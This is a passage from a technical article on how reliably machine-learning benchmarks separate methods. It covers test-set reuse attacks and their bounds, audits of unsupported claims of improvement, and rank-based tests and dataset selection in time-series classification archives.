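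More looks allow more. A cheater can submit many random labellings and combine them by a vote in which the labellings with higher scores count for more. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, asked how the number of classes changes what such attacks can achieve. They proved that someone who begins with no knowledge of the labels, and sees Q scores, can exceed the chance accuracy of 1/C by at most about

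max{ √( Q / (C·m) ), Q / m }

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. When Q is below m/C the first term is the larger, and reaching a given excess then takes a number of scores proportional to the number of classes. For an excess of one point on 50,000 test examples, the formula gives about 10 scores with two classes and 500 with 100 classes.

Beyond 100 classes, the protection in this example stops growing because the second term becomes the larger one. That term corresponds to working out the labels of individual test examples, which takes very roughly one score per label, and extra classes hardly slow this down. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50,000 images, the first term applies only up to about 50 scores.

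Feldman and colleagues also devised attacks, but their efficient one needed a number of scores that grew with the square of the number of classes, and they left open whether the true growth was linear or quadratic. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) showed that it is linear, using efficient attacks that match the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. Its attack for small Q divides the test examples into groups, tries a single class for a whole group, keeps that class if the score is at least what chance would give, and otherwise switches the group to another class. The attacker can fix all the submissions in advance and use the scores only to choose the final answer, so adapting each submission to the previous scores gives no real advantage in the worst case.

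Real researchers start with a good classifier, which leaves fewer plausible labels for each image. Feldman and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 that was 75.1% accurate, allowing each attack 5,200 accuracy scores. An attack that started from the network's own class scores raised the measured accuracy by 0.42 points. Restricting it to the 10,000 images on which the network was least confident increased the gain to 1.44 points. The best attack also chose only between the network's two most likely classes for each image, and gained 3.0 points. That gain is about 15 times the standard error of an ImageNet score and came purely from exploiting the test set.

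The last attack worked best because it reduced the problem to two classes. Feldman and colleagues suggest treating C in the bound as the number of plausible labels for a hard example, and m as the number of hard examples. In CUB, the hard cases are often pairs of similar species, so the effective number of classes may be much closer to two than to 200.

The 3 points came from a deliberate attack, and Feldman and colleagues doubt that a well-meaning researcher would find anything as sophisticated by accident. They cite studies by Recht and colleagues, who collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by the original procedures and found that the best models still did well on them. Scores fell on the new images, but Acharya and Suresh report that Recht and colleagues attributed hardly any of the drop to adaptive reuse. The number of classes may be one reason, but it can't be the only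 one, since CIFAR-10 has only ten. Small test sets offer much less protection, because both terms of the bound grow as m shrinks. The reported SAXVSM error on Beef, apparently tuned on the test data, shows how large the effect can be with 30 examples.

### How often published improvements hold up

Several audits have checked published claims against test-set noise. They work from published figures, which usually omit the disagreement rate, so all of them have to estimate it.

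Card and colleagues examined language benchmarks, mostly from the GLUE collection. They took the best accuracy on each task as of May 2020, estimated the disagreement rate from the predictions of strong models, and calculated the smallest gain detectable with 80% power. The table compares this with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record.

| Task | Test examples | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
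|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed gain was much too small to detect reliably. Card and colleagues estimate that about 51% of all the comparisons they collected would have been statistically significant. Most of the papers had not reported a significance test. Card and colleagues suggest enlarging or retiring SST-2 and MRPC.

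*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed that their method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers supported this with a significance test. Half the classification papers with a separate test set used 500 images or fewer, and the median accuracy gap between the two best methods was one percentage point.

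For 43 classification papers that gave enough detail, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the winner. That probability was above 5% in 86% of the papers and above 30% in 58%. They calculate that supporting a one-point gain takes at least eight times the median test set size of 500 images.

The 86% figure seems more reliable than the 58%. Papers don't report how often two methods are both right, so Christodoulou and colleagues used 67%, the median from separate experiments with five networks on 12 tasks. Two methods with accuracies around 90% must both be right at least 80% of the time, so 67% is impossible for them. In such cases, they used the nearest possible value. This makes the most pessimistic assumption, that the two methods never fail on the same image. For 500 images and accuracies of 91% and 90%, it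 gives a probability of about 30% that the winner is no better. With a disagreement rate of 6%, the probability is about 18%, and even with a rate of 2% it is about 6%, still above the 5% threshold. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with values higher and lower than 67% and found that their conclusions held.

The audit also covers only test-set noise. Training-set variation and any selection by test score would make the claims less secure.

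*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reached a milder verdict on claims about language models compressed to reduce running costs. Of 16 eligible claims, five gave too little information to assess. Only one of the other 11 had too few test items, with 1,838 against a requirement of 2,010. That verdict assumes a disagreement rate of 13% and reverses if the rate is below 11.9%. But the audit covered only whether the tests could detect a difference of two points. Detecting a one-point difference would take four times as many items, about 8,000.

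Some papers report performance figures that are not even consistent with one another. Fazekas and Kovács tested 100 highly cited papers on medical image processing and found this problem in about 30% of them, according to *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026).

Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared the top models (usually 20) in pairs on each of ten public leaderboards that average scores over several tasks. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better average had a lead that was more than tiny relative to how much it varied between tasks, won on more than 60% of the tasks, and stayed ahead when up to a fifth of the tasks were removed. The share of pairs that failed at least one check ranged from 39% on a general-knowledge test for language models to 75% on a forecasting benchmark. When a pair fails, the average depends heavily on which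 tasks are in the benchmark, but the lead isn't necessarily due to chance, since a model can be reliably better on average and still lose on half the tasks.

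## Comparing methods across many small datasets

The Beef dataset has only 30 test spectra, too few to separate two good methods, so a lead on it alone means very little. A method that also leads on most of the other datasets in the UCR archive is much less likely to be ahead by luck. Comparisons across an archive therefore treat datasets, rather than test examples, as the observations. Each dataset contributes one score per method, so the sample size is the number of datasets, D.

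Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, gave the standard account of comparing methods across datasets. He assumes that each score is a reliable estimate, preferably from the same resamples for every method. Resamples of one dataset overlap, which makes the error of their average hard to estimate. A comparison across datasets doesn't need that error because it relies on how much the gap between two methods varies from one dataset to the next. Demšar therefore considers such comparisons simpler than those on a single dataset, although the number of datasets, D, is usually well below 30 and can be as low as five.

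### Ranks, tests and the critical difference diagram

Averaging accuracies over datasets is questionable because a five-point difference can mean different things on an easy problem and a hard one, and one extreme result can outweigh many ordinary ones. Demšar recommends ranks instead. On each dataset, the most accurate method gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on, and tied methods share the average of their ranks. The table shows three invented methods on eight invented datasets, with accuracies in percent.

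| Dataset | Test examples | A | B | C | Ranks of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 30 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 50 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | 100 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 200 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 6 | 500 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 89.0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 76.0 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 75.0 | 83.0 | 70.0 | 2, 1, 3 |
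| Average | | 82.7 | 83.4 | 76.9 | 1.25, 1.75, 3 |

The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. With K methods and average ranks R̄, its statistic is

12D / (K(K + 1)) · ( Σ R̄² − K(K + 1)²/4 )

which here is 8 × (1.25² + 1.75² + 3² − 12) = 13. If the three methods were equally good, the statistic would exceed about 6 only 5% of the time, so at least one method really differs from the others.

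To find out which pairs differ, Demšar proposed the Nemenyi test. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

q · √( K(K + 1) / (6D) )

where q depends on the number of methods and is 2.343 for three methods at the 5% level. The critical difference here is 1.17. A and B are both significantly better than C, but they are only 0.5 apart.

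For comparing two methods, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It numbers the eight gaps between A and B from 1 for the smallest to 8 for the largest, ignoring which method won. A's wins are the six smallest gaps, and their numbers add up to 21. B's wins are numbered 7 and 8, which add up to 15. With eight datasets, the smaller sum must be 3 or less for a significant result, so the difference between A and B is not significant. If B's two wins had been the smallest gaps, its sum would have been 3 and A would have been significantly better, although the average ranks would be the same.

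A critical difference diagram places each method on a line at its average rank, with the best on the right, and uses a bar to join each group of methods that don't differ significantly. In the invented example, one bar would join A and B, and C would stand alone. Almost all papers on time series classification now use these diagrams.

### Why the curators dropped the Nemenyi test

The Nemenyi test compares methods by their average ranks, which depend on the other methods included, so adding or removing methods can change the result for a given pair. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) illustrate this in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* with two invented methods on 20 datasets. Each method scores 80% on the ten datasets where the other scores 50%, so neither is better overall. When three more methods are added, the average ranks of the first two differ by 1.5, which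 exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so the difference between them counts as significant.

Real classifiers show the same effect. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with a refined version of it on 54 datasets, each time including a different two of five other classifiers. The difference was significant in seven of the ten combinations. The Wilcoxon test uses only the two methods' own results, so it gave the same p-value, 0.0002, every time.

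The Nemenyi test can also miss large differences. In another of their examples, the comparison includes two methods that clearly differ and three much better ones. With 20 datasets, a simple count of wins and losses would detect the difference between the first two 94% of the time. The Nemenyi test would detect it about 5% of the time, because its critical difference grows with the number of methods.

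Dau and colleagues followed this advice and replaced the Nemenyi test with Wilcoxon tests on every pair of methods. With many pairs, some differences will look significant by chance, so they applied the Holm correction. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In the invented table, A and B each beat C on all eight datasets (p = 0.008), and both differences are still significant after the correction. The difference between A and B (p = 0.74) is not significant.

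This fixes the test but not the diagram, which still orders methods by average rank. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, compared published results on 108 UCR datasets. When they replaced ResNet, one of the weaker methods, with STSF, another weaker method, DrCIF overtook InceptionTime and the difference between them became significant. STSF is a weaker relative of DrCIF. A weaker relative often beats a rival on datasets that suit both related methods, which worsens the rival's average rank, but it seldom beats the stronger method. Researchers can therefore improve their method's position without changing the method, by including several weakened versions of it in the comparison. Significance can also change, because Holm's threshold for one pair depends on the p-values of the others.

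Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues recommend ordering methods by a measure that other methods can't affect and reporting each pairwise comparison separately. Average accuracy is such a measure, but using it brings back the problem that ranks were meant to solve. In the invented table, B has the higher average accuracy and A has the better average rank, so we can't tell from either summary which method is better.

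### How a small dataset enters the average

In that table, A wins on six datasets by one test example each, while B wins on two datasets by a total of 260 examples. Ranks count all these wins equally, so a difference of one spectrum on dataset 2 separates A and B by a full place, just as the ten-point gap on dataset 7 does.

*The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) collects published accuracies of six classifiers on 25 datasets in which each example consists of several time series recorded together. One dataset, AtrialFibrillation, has three classes and 15 test recordings. The six classifiers got between two and six recordings right, and guessing would get about five. These results are almost no evidence of which classifier is better, but in an average rank AtrialFibrillation counts as much as FaceDetection, which has 3,524 test examples.

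This kind of noise usually hides differences between methods without favouring either one. Suppose two methods disagree on 10% of examples, and one is truly two percentage points more accurate on every dataset. With 30 test examples per dataset, the better method wins on just over half of the datasets, ties on 23% and loses on 26%. Counting wins and losses would then require roughly 80 datasets for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With unlimited test examples, the better method would win every time, and six datasets would be enough.

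Training-set variation works in much the same way, provided that lucky and unlucky training sets are about equally common for both methods, which is not always true. Average ranks from single splits favour a method that usually wins narrowly but occasionally fails badly, as XLM-RoBERTa did on the Yelp reviews.

Resampling each dataset reduces both kinds of noise. In *Bake off redux*, Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall (2023) repeated the large comparison of time-series classifiers. They used 30 resamples per dataset instead of 100 because they found that 30 were enough to keep small changes in accuracy from affecting the ranks.

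### The case for many small datasets

The 80 datasets in that calculation contain 2,400 test examples in total. A single test set would need about 1,960 to detect the same two-point gap, so spreading the examples over many datasets loses little precision. It also shows how often a method does well on problems it was not designed for, which matters to someone choosing a method for a new problem. A very precise score on StarLightCurves measures performance on only one problem. When the true gap varies from dataset to dataset, adding test examples to the same datasets soon stops helping, and only adding datasets makes the comparison more certain.

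Demšar argues against counting only the wins that are significant on their own dataset. In his extreme example, one algorithm beats another on all of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Any single win could be luck, but it is very unlikely that all of them are. Results from many small datasets can therefore provide strong evidence together, even if none of them is conclusive.

The rankings have also held up in one test on data from outside the archive. Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall worried that years of development on the same archive had fitted algorithms to it, so they assembled 30 further datasets. The two algorithms that led on the 112 archive datasets, MultiROCKET+Hydra and HIVE-COTE 2.0, also led on these 30. Some of the 30 were older datasets that earlier comparisons had left out because their series differed in length or had missing values, and 11 were completely new.

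This analysis assumes that the datasets are independent draws from the problems people care about, which is only roughly true. Dau and colleagues acknowledge that the archive reflects its curators' interests, such as insects and astronomy, and whatever data was easy to obtain. Several of its datasets contain outlines of finger bones from the same collection of X-rays. Two of the datasets of Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, both on the reception of online news, have the same series and splits but different labels. Such near-duplicates make the effective D smaller than the number of datasets in the table.

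### The mix of sizes decides the winner

Gay and Lemaire object that an average over the archive hides why a method does well. They ranked 11 classifiers by single-split accuracy, first on the ten datasets with at least 1,000 training examples and then on progressively larger groups that added smaller datasets. The table compares SNB, the improved naive Bayes method, with three of the other classifiers and gives the Nemenyi critical difference.

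| Training examples | Datasets | Critical difference | SNB | ST | CoTE | BoPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 10 | 4.77 | 3.40 | 3.05 | 4.10 | 9.60 |
| More than 500 | 22 | 3.22 | 4.00 | 4.07 | 3.64 | 8.96 |
| More than 300 | 42 | 2.33 | 4.82 | 4.50 | 3.37 | 7.87 |
| More than 100 | 57 | 2.00 | 5.54 | 4.54 | 3.30 | 7.90 |
| Any number | 85 | 1.64 | 6.43 | 4.85 | 3.41 | 7.24 |

Because each group contains the one above it, the table understates the change. The last two rows imply that on the 28 datasets with 100 training examples or fewer, SNB has an average rank of about 8.2, compared with 5.9 for BoPF. On the ten largest datasets, SNB is more than six places ahead of BoPF. Which of the two methods ranks higher therefore depends on how many small datasets the archive contains.

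The lead on the ten largest datasets is significant by the Nemenyi test. The reversal on the 28 smallest is not quite significant, since the gap is 2.4 and the critical difference for 28 datasets is about 2.9. The large and small datasets also differ in subject and number of classes, so training size may not be the only cause. Still, SNB's average rank gets worse at every step, which is hard to attribute to a few unusual datasets.

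CoTE, which combines many classifiers, has much the same rank throughout and the best average rank across all 85 datasets. On the ten largest, ST, WEASEL (average rank 3.25) and SNB all rank ahead of it, though by much less than the critical difference. CoTE may be the wrong choice for a user with thousands of labelled series, but ten datasets are too few to show which method is best.

### What a median of 217 training examples rewards

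Dempster, Foumani and colleagues (2025) report in *Monash Scalable Time Series Evaluation Repository* that half of the 142 single-series datasets researchers commonly use have 217 training examples or fewer. They argue that the field has consequently specialised in methods that suit small training sets.

Bias and variance may explain why the best method depends on dataset size. Variance is error caused by a method's predictions changing from one training set to another. Bias is the error that would remain if those changes averaged out, because the method is too simple or too rigid for the problem. Variance shrinks as the training set grows, but bias doesn't. Rigid methods with low variance therefore tend to do better on small datasets, and flexible methods with low bias on large ones.

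Dempster and colleagues compared two networks on satellite data about land use in France. A one-layer network with random, untrained filters made fewer errors than an ordinary two-layer network when training data was scarce, but more when it was plentiful. The comparison covers only one dataset and two models, and they acknowledge that other factors can influence learning curves. They also point out that nearly all the leading time-series methods reduce variance in some way, such as by averaging many classifiers, as one would expect if the archive had favored methods that do.

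Their alternative, Monster, has 29 datasets, each with between 10,299 and 59,268,823 time series. It has fixed divisions for five-fold cross-validation, some of which keep all recordings from one person or place together. They predict that different methods will do best on it and that an average over unrelated problems will matter less than results within one field, such as brain recordings.

The 30 additional datasets in *Bake off redux* don't resolve this objection. Their published sizes give a median training set of about 305 series, so *Bake off redux* tested the leading algorithms on new problems of about the same size as the old ones. This doesn't make the UCR results wrong. They are useful to a biologist with 200 labelled series, because the archive's datasets are about that size. But they don't show that the winner is the best method for time series in general.

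### Choosing the datasets

Researchers who report results on only part of an archive can make almost any method look good. Dau and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately silly method that deletes the first quarter of every series and then applies the nearest-neighbour rule as usual. They presented it in a fictional paper as a "novel" distance measure, with real results on 20 archive datasets, and the method beat the ordinary rule on all 20.

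Across all 85 datasets, the silly method won on 19 and lost or drew on 66, where a win meant lowering the error rate by at least one point. The 20 datasets chosen for the fictional paper were those 19 wins plus one with a smaller improvement. The losses were also larger than the wins, with accuracy on MedicalImages falling by 23 points.

Small datasets helped the fictional paper's method look good. The paper highlights a five-point gain on BirdChicken, which is one test example out of 20. Five of its 20 datasets are also finger-bone outlines. Two equally good methods would produce 20 wins out of 20 in only about two of every million comparisons, but a significance test based on that calculation offers no protection if someone looked at the results before choosing the datasets. With 85 datasets to choose from, each method would win on about 40 by luck, which is more than enough to pick 20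 from.

There can be good reasons for using only a subset of the datasets, such as a method being too slow for large ones, and Dau and colleagues ask only that researchers state them. They are more critical of the claim that a method is valuable because it works on some kinds of data, since this is useful only if one can tell in advance which kinds. They recommend plotting each dataset's expected gain, estimated from the training data, against its actual gain on the test data. The plot shows whether a user could have known when to choose the new method.

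### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Selective reporting is still common. Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues surveyed 155 papers that proposed classifiers for multi-series data and tested them on datasets from an archive of 30. Papers from 2025 used 19 of the 30 on average, and some used only four. Twenty-five of the 155 papers had more algorithms than datasets in their comparisons. Only 26 reported resampling or repeated splitting, and nine used cross-validation.

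They enlarge the archive from 30 datasets to 133, which should make differences between methods easier to detect. But 60 of the 133 have at most 200 test examples, and the smallest test set has only four, so a single example there changes accuracy by 25 percentage points.

Dempster and colleagues ran 17 classifiers once each on the default splits, with one fixed seed, and describe the result as a starting point. Only 74 datasets have results for every classifier, mostly because some methods ran out of time or memory on the others. The ranking therefore leaves out many of the largest datasets, where they expect the order to change. HIVE-COTE 2.0 has the best average rank on the 74, but its lead over several others isn't significant.

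*Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (Henderson and Fulcher, 2026) uses resampling much more. It compares six software packages that turn a series into summary statistics, such as its trend or its strongest frequencies. The comparison covers 124 datasets with 30 resamples each, always at the original training and test sizes, and applies the corrected resampled t-test to each dataset separately. The paper reports that 85.3% of the comparisons were ties, meaning that the difference wasn't significant.

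Some of those ties probably reflect the test more than the packages. The correction grows with the ratio of test to training examples, and in the FreezerSmallTrain dataset, 99% of the series are in the test set. The corrected standard error there is about 55 times the uncorrected one, so hardly any difference could be significant. Wins and losses across the archive are more informative. The largest package, tsfresh, was significantly better than the smallest, catch22, on 48 datasets and significantly worse on hardly any, even though about 60% of their comparisons were ties.

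Henderson and Fulcher also object to ranks because ranks hide large differences that can be explained. On Synthetic Control, a package called Kats reached 65.7% while the others averaged 98.1%. Kats doesn't measure the slope of a series, which is the main difference between the classes in that dataset. An average rank would count this 32-point gap as last place, the same as if Kats had trailed by one test example.

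*TabArena* (2025) chose 51 tabular datasets from 1,053 candidates and ran 16 models on them about 25 million times in total. It uses nested cross-validation, with inner splits for tuning each model and outer splits for testing it, and the number of repeats varies by dataset. The maintainers update the benchmark as people find flaws or release new models.

Scoring each dataset carefully doesn't remove the problems of combining the scores. The main leaderboard uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that rates players by whom they beat and, like ranks, ignores the size of a win. Oh analysed the benchmark's three kinds of task separately, which left only eight of the 51 datasets for classification with more than two classes. With eight datasets, a method can lose on at most two and still be significantly better by the Wilcoxon test, and if it loses on two, those must be the two smallest gaps.
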